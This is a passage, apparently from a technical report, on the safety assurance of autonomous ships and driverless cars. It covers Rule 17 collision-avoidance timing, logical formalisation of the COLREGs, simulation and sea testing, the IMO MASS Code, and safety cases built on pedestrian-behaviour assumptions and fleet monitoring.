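Suppose a tanker heading north at 7.02 m/s (about 14 knots) and a container ship heading east at 8.4 m/s (about 16 knots) are on course to reach the same point at the same moment. The tanker is on the container ship's starboard side, so the container ship must give way, but it never does.

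The ships' dimensions and turning rates come from the simulation model in *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues, 2025). The tanker is 305 metres long and can turn 0.0078 radians (0.45°) per second. The container ship is 175 metres long and can turn 0.03 radians (1.7°) per second. Dividing speed by turning rate gives a turning radius of 900 metres for the tanker and 280 metres for the container ship.

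The ships approach each other at √(7.02² + 8.4²), or about 10.9, metres per second. They cannot touch if their midpoints stay at least 240 metres apart, half their combined length. Tracing both paths through the hardest possible turn to starboard gives the following times.

| Time before collision | Distance apart | What is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 12 min | 7.9 km | The tanker sees a steady bearing and holds its course |
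| 6 min | 3.9 km | The container ship has not turned, and the tanker's crew may reasonably decide to act |
| 3 min 20 s | 2.2 km | Last moment for the tanker to turn and keep the ships a kilometre apart |
| 2 min 11 s | 1.4 km | Last moment for the tanker to avoid contact by turning |
| 1 min | 0.65 km | Last moment for the container ship to avoid contact by turning, after which Rule 17 obliges the tanker to act |

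The tanker's duty to act therefore begins more than a minute after the last moment when it could avoid the collision by its own action. If its software waited for the third stage, the tanker would obey the rule but still collide with a ship that did nothing. It has to act in the second stage, when the rule permits it to, and on these figures it should do so more than three minutes before the collision. If the roles were reversed, the container ship's duty would begin about two minutes before the collision, and it could still escape by turning 45 seconds before.

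RSS has a similar rule for junctions, where a car with priority may carry on as long as the other car can still stop. Cars can stop within seconds, but this tanker would need more than nine minutes.

The tanker could still avoid a collision by turning hard to port eight seconds after it was too late to do so by turning to starboard. Rule 17 discourages turning to port because, if the container ship then belatedly turned to starboard, the two ships would be turning towards each other.

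The calculation assumes that both ships reach their full turning rate immediately. Real ships take time to start turning, so their last moments to avoid a collision come earlier than calculated. A safety case would need these times for the actual ship, at different speeds and loads, with an allowance for detecting the other ship and deciding what to do.

### Early, substantial and seamanlike

The give-way ship must take "early and substantial" action, but the regulations do not define either word. Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems*, point to similar difficulties with "safe speed", "ample time", "readily apparent" and "good seamanship". They explain that the rules are deliberately flexible to fit a wide range of situations.

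To put a number on "substantial", Krasowski and colleagues use a turn of about 45° for a crossing and at least 15° for overtaking. But a 45° turn takes their container ship 26 seconds and their tanker 101 seconds, so the tanker has to start much sooner for another crew to notice the turn equally early. A turn that large might also be impossible in a narrow strait.

"Good seamanship" is harder still, because it means whatever experienced sailors would consider prudent in the circumstances. The COLREGs also allow a ship to depart from the rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger. Software that followed every specific rule to the letter could therefore still violate the general requirement of good seamanship.

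Ships make substantial turns partly because a turn is also a signal, in the sense that Markkula and colleagues describe for road users. A crew watching radar may not notice five changes of 3°, but will probably notice one of 15° or more. Ships also signal with their whistles. One short blast means "I am turning to starboard", two mean "I am turning to port", and three mean that the engines are running astern. Five or more short blasts mean that a crew doubts whether the other ship is doing enough to avoid a collision.

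Crews can also agree on a manoeuvre by radio, but the wrong ship may answer or the crews may misunderstand each other. Digital messages could make this exchange easier for machines. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) recommends standard ways for ships to share their routes and intentions. Ships could possibly do this through a radio data system called VDES. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* lists two resolutions on VDES, one bringing it into the organisation's rules and one setting performance standards. A navigation system would still need to check that the other ship was following the route it had broadcast.

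### The rules as logical formulas

Several groups have translated parts of the COLREGs into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must be true at particular times. Krasowski and colleagues build on one such translation. Its first condition is that a collision is possible. One ship's velocity must lead it into the other if neither changes course, and the collision must be close enough in time:

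|**v**₁ − **v**₂| ≥ |**p**₁ − **p**₂| / *h*.

Here **v** is velocity, **p** is position and *h* is the software's look-ahead time. With *h* set to ten minutes, the tanker and the container ship meet this condition once they are within 6.6 kilometres of each other.

A ship is the give-way vessel in a crossing if a collision is possible and the other ship is in the sector to its right and heading towards its left. Similar formulas define the other roles. An earlier proof showed that the formulas for different encounters can never be true of the same two ships at the same time, so the software cannot assign a ship two conflicting roles.

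Formulas like these let a computer check thousands of simulated voyages for compliance, but the result depends on the numbers they contain. In one set of tests, a give-way ship had 90 seconds to remove the risk of collision, and the tanker met the crossing rule in 89% of cases. When Krasowski and colleagues allowed 15 more seconds, compliance rose to 98%, although the tanker sailed the same way.

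The model covers only powered ships on the open sea, so it leaves out fishing boats, sailing vessels, shallows and marked channels. It does not represent fog or what another crew has noticed. It also treats ships in pairs. If three ships meet, one may have to hold its course for the second and turn for the third, and the COLREGs give no formula for that.

A ship proven to comply with the rules may still collide with another ship. Krasowski and Althoff used set-based verification to stop a learned controller from taking unsafe actions. Krasowski and colleagues later cited a collision rate of about 3% from that work, in critical tests against a ship on a fixed path. One ship's compliance may not prevent a collision if the other ship ignores its duties.

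### Recorded tracks and reports of collisions

Almost all seagoing ships carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts their position, course and speed. Researchers therefore have large records of ordinary traffic, but close encounters are rare in them. Krasowski and colleagues searched about 30 gigabytes of data on US coastal traffic in January 2019 and used 49 encounters in which two ships came close on intersecting paths. In a few hours, the drone in Aachen filmed about 30 times that number of pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

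Tracks show when a ship turned and how closely it passed, so they can reveal departures from the rules, but not whether the crews had agreed on something else by radio or whether the stand-on ship sounded its whistle. Any estimate of how often crews break the rules also depends on how the analyst defines words such as "early". An extra 15 seconds can raise a simulated tanker's compliance from 89% to 98%, so a similar choice could easily double or halve the number of violations counted in real traffic.

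Collision reports contain more detail about causes, but counting the violations in them does not show how dangerous a violation is. Suppose 80% of collisions involve a violation. If 20% of uneventful encounters also involve one, a violation multiplies the risk of collision by 16, but if 80% do, it makes no difference.

The count is also likely to be high. The COLREGs require both ships to act before a collision becomes unavoidable, so investigators can nearly always find something one of the crews should have done.

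Zhang and colleagues repeat an estimate that human error accounts for 89–96% of collisions. Such figures don't establish that machines could prevent most collisions, although supporters of autonomous ships sometimes read them that way. Collision reports leave out encounters in which a crew prevented a collision after someone else's mistake, as the tanker's crew could have done. A machine would have to do this as well as crews do, and also avoid their errors.

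### Inferring what another ship intends

A stand-on ship needs to know whether the give-way ship is about to turn. Trevisan, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues mention methods that infer a ship's planned route by Bayesian reasoning or account for its manoeuvring behaviour when assessing risk (*Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways*, 2026).

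An example with invented numbers shows how Bayesian reasoning could help with the second stage of Rule 17. Suppose that 2% of give-way ships never turn, and that 90% of those that do turn have started by six minutes before the collision. If the container ship has not turned by then, the chance that it never will is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 17%.

If 99% of the ships that turn have started by four minutes before, a ship that has not started by then has about a 67% chance of not turning. The tanker's software could treat it as "apparent" that the other ship is not acting once this probability passes a threshold such as 30%. A ship that turns slowly loses more by waiting, so its software could use a lower threshold.

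Engineers could estimate these percentages from AIS records, but those records describe how crews behave towards crewed ships, and crews might behave differently towards a crewless one. If they learned that autonomous ships always move out of the way early, some crews might rely on them to turn, much as Millard-Ball expects pedestrians to rely on autonomous cars to stop. The autonomous ships' caution would then make the percentages wrong.

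Trevisan and colleagues have built a planner that goes beyond prediction and considers how the other vessel will respond. It is for small boats in Amsterdam's canals, where vessels have little room. The planner works in a cycle:

1. It observes the other vessel's position and velocity, and estimates where that vessel is heading by assuming it will keep the same velocity.
2. It samples many possible sequences of control actions for both vessels together.
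3. It gives each combination a cost for collisions, slow progress and breaches of the traffic rules.
4. It averages the samples, giving the cheapest ones the most weight, and carries out the first action for its own vessel.

Like Trautman's robot in the dining hall, the boat plans for everyone at once, so its plan can include others making room. In 780 simulated runs, it always reached its goal without a collision or deadlock, and did better than a version that ignored the interaction. The planner penalizes rule-breaking but does not forbid it, so the boat can break a rule when no permitted path exists. This is useful in a blocked canal, but the design alone is therefore not enough to show compliance in a safety case.

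Each vessel runs its own copy of the planner, so the tests show how well vessels cooperate when they use the same planning method. A human skipper might make room later than the planner predicts, or not at all.

### Simulated ships that keep the rules

The Intelligent Sailing Model of Krasowski and colleagues provides simulated ships for testing other navigation software. They compare it to the intelligent driver model used for road traffic. Each simulated ship follows a series of waypoints. When a ship must give way under one of the logical formulas, the model adds waypoints around the other ship, and a controller steers along them within the ship's speed and turning-rate limits.

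The model was tested in encounters between two ships. In some, both ships used the model, and in others, one ship followed a fixed path without reacting to anything.

| Test | Collisions with the container ship | Collisions with the tanker |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 critical encounters, both ships use the model | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 critical encounters, other ship on a fixed path | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| 49 encounters from AIS records | 0% | 0% |

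In every collision, the modelled ship was the stand-on vessel. Krasowski and colleagues had left out the rule on last-minute manoeuvres because ships do not need it if everyone follows the other rules. The modelled ship therefore follows only the first stage of Rule 17 and holds its course while it is the stand-on vessel. They recommend adding an emergency mode, but expect this to be difficult when more than two ships are involved.

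The researchers designed the 2,000 encounters to be dangerous, so the collision percentages do not estimate risk at sea. The 49 recorded encounters are more realistic but too few to show that collisions are rare. With no collisions in 49 independent trials, the true rate could still be about 6%.

Simulated ships that always follow the rules can hide mistakes by the software under test, as can simulated drivers who always brake in time. If the software fails to give way, the other ship holds its course and may well hit it, so the test exposes the mistake. But if the software controls the stand-on ship and waits too long to act, the simulated give-way ship turns and hides the error. Testing for this error requires simulated ships that turn late, turn the wrong way or never turn. If the aim is to estimate a collision rate, these behaviours must occur in roughly the proportions found in real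 traffic.

The tests of many early algorithms were far less demanding. *On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms* (Porres, Azimi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 132 papers from 2010 to 2020. Of these, 86 relied on simulations with between one and 12 scenarios, usually designed by hand. Three used a real or model boat, and the other 43 reported no validation. Only 48% aimed to comply with the COLREGs.

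Porres and colleagues propose using a neural network to search for difficult scenarios. The network predicts which starting positions and speeds will cause trouble, a simulator runs those, and the results are used to improve the network's predictions. They tried this on a learned collision-avoidance system, with a limit of 6,000 scenarios, and most of those the network selected proved challenging.

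Such a search finds weaknesses quickly, but it doesn't measure how often they would lead to collisions at sea. If 500 of 6,000 selected scenarios ended in a collision, the collision rate at sea would still be unknown. The accelerated road tests described earlier solve this by weighting each crash by how likely it is in real traffic. To do the same for ships, researchers would need a good estimate of how often crews fail to give way.

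### Trials on water and with crews

Trevisan and colleagues also tested their planner outdoors on two small prototype boats, neither of which had a mariner at the controls. The boats met 20 times, head-on or crossing, without a collision or a breach of the rules. The trial showed that the planner can run on a boat's own computer in real wind and water. Twenty encounters are too few to judge reliability with much confidence, since a system that failed in one encounter in eight would still have about a 7% chance of getting through all 20 without a failure.

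Porres and colleagues describe a series of test levels proposed by Lokukaluge Perera. At the first level, all the ships are simulated. At the second, a real or model ship sails in restricted waters among simulated ones. At the third, all the ships are real and sail on the open sea. Even tests at the third level provide little evidence about human behaviour if every crew is following a script.

A bridge simulator, which has working controls and a projected view of the sea, suits that question better. Researchers could put officers on the give-way ship in a crossing, tell half of them that the other ship has no crew, and measure when they turn and whether they radio the other ship. Varying how early the other ship moves would show whether officers come to rely on it to turn when it always acts first. The same design could test officers on the stand-on ship, who must decide when to stop waiting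 for the other ship to act, the decision that Rule 17 leaves most open.

Officers in a simulator expect something to happen, while an officer at sea may have been on watch for hours at night without meeting another ship. Simulator results would therefore probably overstate how attentive crews are. Sea trials with ordinary crews could correct for this, but only for encounters that are safe to stage, which excludes the last two minutes of the tanker example.

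### How DNV would test a navigation system

DNV is a Norwegian classification society, a company that inspects and certifies ships. Its paper *Towards Assurance of Autonomous Ship Navigation Systems* describes confidence in safety as one of the greatest challenges for autonomous shipping and says DNV is developing a framework to provide that confidence.

Vasanthan and colleagues at DNV describe a prototype for the testing part. A scenario manager sets the positions, courses and speeds of the ships. The navigation system then steers through the simulated encounter, and an automatic evaluator scores the result against the COLREGs. The scores guide the choice of further scenarios, so the tests concentrate on situations the system handles badly.

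A human tester starts the process, checks some cases by hand and investigates odd results. Testers can also recreate known accidents or try something they expect, from experience, to confuse the software. They learn what the system can and cannot do, and they base their trust in it on that knowledge. Vasanthan and colleagues argue that testers take on some of the responsibility that navigators used to have.

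An experienced mariner who tests the system could notice that a manoeuvre follows the coded rules but is poor seamanship. The tester's trust is still weak evidence by itself, because someone who has watched thousands of successful runs may become complacent. The safety case should record what the tester tried, what went wrong and why the remaining problems are acceptable, so that others can challenge the tester's conclusions.

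New technology at sea must also satisfy an equivalence principle, which requires an unconventional design to be at least as safe as a conventional one. Vasanthan and colleagues point out that nobody has a good baseline for human navigators. Another difficulty is that European rules on marine equipment do not explicitly require new tests after each software update.

DNV's *Specific MASS Concepts & Risk Evaluation Technique Proposed for Testing the RBAT* (2021) sets out, for the European Maritime Safety Agency, a method of evaluating risk that does not require one of these missing numbers, the probability of a failure. Because the probability of a software failure is so hard to predict, analysts ask how bad the worst outcome could be and how effective the safeguards against it are, instead of multiplying the probability of a failure by its consequences. A safeguard counts as independent only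 if whatever caused the failure cannot disable it too.

For the tanker, the worst outcome is a collision, and the safeguards might include a separate alarm that sounds if a ship on a steady bearing has not turned by a set time. Engineers can check whether the alarm works without knowing how often software fails. Even with this method, they still need to know how often other ships fail to give way, because an alarm that is adequate for one such failure a year may not be adequate for one a day, particularly if a person has to respond to it.

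### The operator on shore

The operator will often be on land. Zhang and colleagues distinguish remote control, in which an operator steers the ship, from remote supervision, in which the operator watches and intervenes when needed. Some supervisors decide when to take over, while others stand by until the system alerts them. In their review of 100 studies, Zhang and colleagues found that unsafe human actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies, which is when the safety case relies most on the operator.

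Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) give a test for such a role in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*. The task must be clear and suited to the context, the person must be able to do it with the support available, and it must not conflict with their other duties. Porter and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect someone to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly.

Ships do better than cars on this test because their encounters are slower, but there is less time to spare than it seems. If an operator needs two minutes to understand the tanker's situation and order a turn, the alarm must sound at least 4 minutes 11 seconds before the collision to avoid contact, or 5 minutes 20 seconds to keep the ships a kilometre apart. The operator may run out of time if another ship they are supervising also needs help, or if the connection drops for a minute.

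Sounding the alarm earlier gives the operator more time to respond but causes more false alarms, because many give-way ships turn late. With the invented figures used above for Bayesian inference, an alarm six minutes before the predicted collision would be unnecessary about five times in six. Operators who hear mostly false alarms tend to respond more slowly. The tanker should therefore be able to turn by itself if nobody responds in time, with the operator as an additional safeguard.

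### The international code

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first code for maritime autonomous surface ships, the MASS Code, in May 2026. According to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*, the code has applied to cargo ships since 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. Under the code, autonomous and remotely controlled ships should be as safe as conventional ones, and the master remains responsible for the ship even when not on board.

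Baird Maritime's *IMO finalises new safety code for autonomous ships* lists chapters in the draft on risk assessment, system design, software, safety of navigation and remote operations. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships*, notes that IMO's earlier review of its treaties had left open the master's legal role on an autonomous ship and the responsibilities of remote operators. Keeping the master responsible settles part of this in principle, but a master on shore who is responsible for a collision also needs enough time and information to prevent it.

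Countries will next try out the code in an "experience-building phase". IMO's Maritime Safety Committee is due to set up a working group for this phase at its next meeting, which PortNews' *IAPH urges IMO to update 22-year-old ship and port security code* (2026) dates to 14–18 December 2026. Work on a mandatory code should begin in 2028. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew*, the mandatory code is expected to be adopted by 1 July 2030 and to enter into force on 1 January 2032.

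Those years of trials could supply some of the missing data if IMO asks operators to report encounters as well as accidents. The most useful records would show when each give-way ship turned to avoid an autonomous one, how close the two came, and how often the autonomous ship or its operator had to act first.

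## Assembling the evidence into one safety argument

A regulator deciding whether to allow a driverless car on public roads needs to see how the proofs, traffic counts, experiments and crash records fit together and what remains uncertain. In June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules approved two regulations that require manufacturers to explain this in a safety case.

### The argument for one crossing

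Suppose a company runs driverless taxis in one city, in daylight and dry weather, on roads with a limit of 50 km/h. Its top claim is that the fleet will injure at most 100 pedestrians per billion encounters at crossings without signals. This figure and the rates below are invented. For comparison, human drivers in Waymo's areas would have about 170 pedestrian injury crashes per billion encounters if they passed two pedestrians a mile. Nobody knows the rate for careful and competent drivers, so the company would have to defend its choice of 100.

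The upper part of the argument can follow a pattern by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. They divide the claim that a system is sufficiently safe into one claim about the conditions it is meant for and another about what happens outside them. Within those conditions, developers identify the hazardous scenarios and write a "safe operating concept", which specifies how the system must behave to mitigate them. They then show that the design meets this specification at every level, from the whole vehicle down to its parts. For the crossing, the top claim needs these subclaims:

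- The company has described the crossings, traffic and weather correctly, and the car recognises when it is leaving those conditions and remains safe when it does.
- The car detects every pedestrian in view early enough to respond.
- If a pedestrian keeps within five stated limits, the car will not hit them.
- People break those limits rarely enough, and the car responds well enough when they do, to keep injuries below the target.
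- After a collision, the car does not make the injury worse.
- The company will notice if any of this stops being true.

A proof covers only pedestrians who keep within the limits, so each assumption needs its own evidence.

| What the car assumes of the pedestrian | Evidence | Remaining doubt | What the car does if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not step out inside its stopping distance | Counts from film of crossings and from the fleet's own logs | People who learn that the car always yields may step out later | Brakes as hard as it can, and steers away only if the space beside it is clear |
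| Moves no faster than 4.6 m/s | Measured crossing speeds | Some runners are faster, and the samples are small | Slows and keeps a larger area clear as soon as the person speeds up |
| Does not stop or turn back in the lane | Film of crossings and experiments with a disguised driver | People do this more often when the car itself moves unexpectedly | Brakes, then waits until the lane is empty |
| Does not emerge too late from behind a parked vehicle | Crash reconstructions and simulation | Recordings contain few such cases, and some simulators leave them out | Brakes, having already slowed on the approach |
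| Does not set off just as the car pulls away | Virtual-reality experiments and a cognitive model that predicted their results | The timing may change once people know the car | Stops again, within a metre if it pulled away at walking pace |

The company then estimates how much harm each broken assumption causes. One encounter can break two assumptions, as when a child runs out from behind a van, so the company counts each encounter once, under the more dangerous violation.

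| Broken assumption | Breaches per million encounters | Share that injure someone | Injuries per billion encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps out inside the stopping distance | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Runs faster than assumed | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| Stops or turns back in the lane | 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 |
| Emerges too late from behind a parked vehicle | 5 | 1 in 200 | 25 |
| Sets off as the car pulls away | 200 | 1 in 20,000 | 10 |
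| **Total** | | | **60** |

That leaves 40 injuries per billion for sensor failures, software faults and behaviour that nobody thought to list.

The table also shows which estimates matter most. Late step-outs would use up the whole reserve if they were five times as frequent as estimated, but people emerging from behind parked vehicles would do so at only 2.6 times the estimated frequency. The company could improve the argument most by having the car pass parked vans at 30 km/h, because at that speed it can stop in 10 metres instead of 23.

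These margins assume that only one estimate is wrong. If residents get used to the cars and take more risks of every kind, all five rates may rise together, and a two-thirds increase in each would use up the reserve. Such a policy-induced shift is therefore a greater threat to this argument than an error in any single measurement.

More data will reduce some of these doubts, but counting cannot reveal an assumption that is missing from the list. The SACE diagrams use black squares to mark where a claim needs a further argument for trusting it, and one of these squares marks the list of hazardous scenarios. For the crossing, that argument might describe who searched for missing assumptions, what incidents they studied and how many new assumptions they found in the last few searches.

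### What the guides ask about other road users

Under the SACE guidance, developers define how their system interacts with its environment, including other autonomous systems, and analyse its decisions in those interactions. Hawkins and colleagues leave out three things this argument needs. They assume that "sufficiently safe" is already defined. They cover only work done before the system enters service, so the monitoring has to come from elsewhere. They also deal with one autonomous system at a time and do not cover the extra risks when several work together.

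Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, place SACE within a larger argument. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. It has four parts:

- an ethics argument, about trade-offs between safety and values such as fairness and privacy;
- a system safety argument, based on SACE;
- an argument about models trained for one purpose, such as detecting pedestrians;
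- an argument about general-purpose models, such as a language model that advises the car to slow down when a ball rolls into the road.

The ethics argument also covers how the 60 injuries per billion are distributed among pedestrians. If children or people with impaired sight suffer most of them, the fleet could meet its target while exposing these groups to far more risk than anyone else. A developer would still depend mainly on the SACE part to address how pedestrians behave.

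UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 with Koopman as its main author, requires a safety case for driverless vehicles and lists topics that the case must address. It has a chapter on interaction with people and other road users, and it requires safety performance indicators. Its lists help find missing assumptions, but it does not specify how well the vehicle must drive.

The consultancy Adelard published safety case templates for autonomous systems in 2021. They cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, an architecture with a safety monitor, components that use machine learning, and changes to the system over time. None of these is specifically about other road users, so an assumption about their behaviour would enter through the hazard analysis. The templates also include standard forms for "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false. One defeater for most of the counts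 in the crossing argument would be that the filmed pedestrians were facing human drivers.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, instead publishes a list of assurance objectives, grouped by whether they apply to the computation, the architecture around it or the whole platform. Assumptions about pedestrians would belong at the platform level. A developer who meets the objectives still has to build the safety argument.

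A developer could reasonably use SACE for the structure, UL 4600 to look for gaps and Adelard's defeaters to challenge the result. None of them supplies the rates in the table, which have to come from data collected on the street.

The method also has critics. Habli and colleagues trace safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. They acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a way of regulating, and that industries adopt them largely because they seem sensible. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, a review warned that a safety case can become a paper exercise. A company could fill in every cell of the tables above with plausible numbers without learning anything about the pedestrians its vehicles encounter.

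### Contracts between the parts of the car

Different teams and suppliers build the car's sensors, prediction software, planner and brakes. An assurance contract records what one module guarantees, what must be true for the guarantee to hold, and what evidence supports it. The half-second reaction time in the crossing example might rest on three contracts:

- The perception module reports any pedestrian in view within 60 metres in no more than 0.2 seconds, in daylight and dry weather.
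- The planner orders braking within 0.1 seconds of that report.
- The brakes reach 6 m/s² within 0.2 seconds of the order, on a dry road.

To combine the modules, engineers check that something else guarantees each condition. The operational design domain covers the weather conditions, and the perception module guarantees the timely reports that the planner requires. The remaining conditions, called behavioural assumptions, concern people outside the car, who have not agreed to meet them.

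Contracts show how a change in one module can weaken a claim about pedestrians. If a supplier makes the perception module more accurate but the module now takes 0.4 seconds, the stopping distance grows from 23 to about 26 metres. The car can then no longer stop in time for some pedestrians it would previously have avoided, even though they behave as before. A contract could also have exposed the conflict behind Waymo's school bus violations if it had barred the software from classifying the car as blocking a bus whose stop arm was out.

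Regulators are considering a similar division of the approval process. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that summarises vehicle-regulation documents, British officials presented initial thoughts in October 2026 on approving an automated driving system separately from the vehicle. This would avoid assessing the same system again for each new model of car. The officials expect difficulties because some requirements are hard to split, suppliers may withhold information and legal responsibility could become unclear.

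Some cars use an end-to-end system, in which a single AI model handles the whole task from perception to decision, leaving few modules to write contracts for. Japan has proposed that the UN group examine such systems because their decisions are hard to inspect or reproduce, which also makes the causes of accidents hard to find. Engineers can still write a contract for the whole model or put a conventional safety layer around it, but they lose the checks between perception and decision.

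### Watching the assumptions in service

A runtime monitor is software that checks, as the car drives, whether the assumptions behind its current plan still hold. If the plan assumes a pedestrian will move no faster than 4.6 m/s, the monitor triggers braking when their measured speed exceeds that limit. The monitor cannot help when somebody steps out within the car's stopping distance.

Safety performance indicators track a whole fleet over weeks. An indicator could count pedestrians who enter the lane within one second of the car starting to move, to test the assumption that nobody starts crossing just as the car pulls away.

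A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day and pass two pedestrians per mile has 1.4 million encounters a week. At the assumed rate of 200 breaches per million encounters, the company expects 280 breaches a week. The standard deviation of that count due to chance is about 17 (the square root of 280), so a threshold of 330, three standard deviations above the average, would give a false alarm only about once in ten years.

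The company then releases an update that makes its cars pull away sooner, and the next weekly count is 392, or 280 per million encounters. The estimate for this cause therefore rises from 10 to 14 injuries per billion, and the total from 60 to 64. The fleet is still well within its target of 100, but the assumption has failed, so engineers look at where the breaches happened.

| Place | Encounters | Breaches | Breaches per million |
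|---|---|---|---|
| Near schools | 70,000 | 126 | 1,800 |
| Elsewhere | 1,330,000 | 266 | 200 |
| **Whole fleet** | **1,400,000** | **392** | **280** |

The whole increase comes from crossings near schools, where the rate is nine times what the company assumed. If one breach in 20,000 injures someone there too, this cause accounts for 90 injuries per billion encounters near schools. The other four causes, at their usual rates, bring the total there to 140, which is above the target. The company should reverse the update near schools, or make the cars wait longer before moving off, until it has revised the safety case.

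The fleet's expected number of injuries from this cause would rise from about 0.7 a year before the update to about one a year after it. That difference could take decades to detect from injury statistics.

The company should write the rule for reopening the safety case before it sees any counts, because afterwards it will be tempted to explain a bad week away. A workable rule would require a review when any of the following happens:

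- An indicator passes its threshold, for the whole fleet or for one type of place.
- Somebody finds a dangerous encounter that none of the listed assumptions covers.
- An update breaks a contract between modules or changes how the car moves near people.
- The service expands to a new city, new hours or new weather.

The rule should also state what the fleet may do during the review, such as driving near schools only at reduced speed.

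An indicator is useful only if it is related to harm. The European Commission reported to the UN group in October 2026 on tests of several indicators, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from the SHRP2 driving study. GlobalAutoRegs reports that distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that the indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. That is accurate enough for comparing two versions of the software but not for judging single events, because normal driving is so much more common than crashes that most of the alarms would be false. Another limitation is that all the drivers in the study were human.

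### When both vehicles drive themselves

Suppose two companies each prove that their own car is safe in a narrow street if the oncoming car yields. If the two cars meet and neither yields, the assumption in each proof is false, and the cars may collide even though both proofs are valid. Neither company can rely on the other's car to yield until one car is guaranteed to yield regardless of what the other does. A shared priority rule can provide this guarantee, as long as the car with priority still brakes when it detects that the other cannot stop.

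Two cars that yield too readily can get stuck. If both run software that waits two seconds, moves off, and stops again on detecting the other car moving, they may repeat this indefinitely. Random waiting times help. If each car waits a random time between one and five seconds, and they block each other only when they start within half a second of one another, the chance that they block each other is about 23% per attempt. After three attempts, they are still stuck about 1% of the time.

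Two automated ships can disagree about which must give way even when both follow the COLREGs. Suppose one ship approaches another from behind and to the right, close to the angle that separates overtaking from crossing. If it is overtaking, it must give way, but if it is crossing, the ship ahead must. When their sensor readings differ by a fraction of a degree, the approaching ship may classify the encounter as crossing and the ship ahead may classify it as overtaking, so both hold their course. Under the COLREGs, a crew in any doubt about whether its ship is overtaking must assume that it is. Software can follow that rule only if it keeps track of how uncertain its measurements are.

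Common-cause failures matter more when both cars in an encounter run the same software. If two human drivers each overlook one conflict in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, both overlook the same conflict only once in a million. If two identical cars share the flaw that causes the mistake, both may overlook the same conflict once in 1,000. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission has proposed that the UN rules require an emergency recovery plan for faults that affect a whole fleet.

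To analyse hazards across several systems, analysts first list every participant, including ambulances, remote assistance centres and other companies' cars. For each pair, they write down what each assumes about the other and ask what happens if a response is late, missing or misunderstood. They then look for loops in which each participant is waiting for another, and for suppliers or maps that several systems share.

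The number of pairs to check grows quickly with the number of companies. Six companies in one city make 21 pairs, counting encounters between two cars from the same company, and an update by any one company affects six of those pairs. Checking pairs also misses chain reactions like the one Shea-Blymyer and Abbas described. No company is responsible for a safety case that covers all six fleets, and none has the others' software. A city or national regulator could require companies to share their assumptions about priority and yielding, which would reveal the simplest conflicts without disclosing any code.

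### What the UN regulations require

The two UN regulations cover the same subject under different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which authorities approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Neither regulation yet binds every country. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft of Regulation No. 185 to governments on 30 July 2026. It counts as adopted and enters into force unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that, under the 1998 agreement, each country is expected to start incorporating some or all of the global regulation into its own rules, or to say in writing why it cannot. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous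 Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley Austin thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations.

Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their test environments are credible and record safety data in the vehicle, according to UN News (2026). The safety case is central to the regulations. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the regulations rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). The manufacturer must also describe the car's operating conditions, which include other road users and surrounding traffic, according to Sidley.

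The draft that governments discussed in early 2026 states that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the American car industry, objects that this absolute rule takes no account of stopping distances or unpredictable road users. It would prefer a ban on unreasonable risk, which is already the draft's general principle.

Much depends on the meaning of "cause". If a pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the manufacturer could argue, as under RSS, that the pedestrian caused the collision. Proposed guidance from the engineering society SAE sets out a procedure instead of a general definition. When the system is involved in a collision during testing, the manufacturer must find the root cause and, if the system played a part, show before approval how it has dealt with the problem. After approval, the law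 of the country where a collision happens also matters (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)).

The draft also requires performance "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the draft gives no way to measure this. British proposals for the guidance would have each manufacturer explain how it defines and applies the concept, allowing for national differences. The manufacturer could compare the car with a reference driver or specify the behaviour expected of a careful driver (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026)). This flexibility is sensible while the reference drivers in Regulation No. 157 still perform poorly in near-crashes, but it lets a manufacturer choose the standard that suits its car. An approval authority should at least ask for the result of a comparison with a second reference driver.

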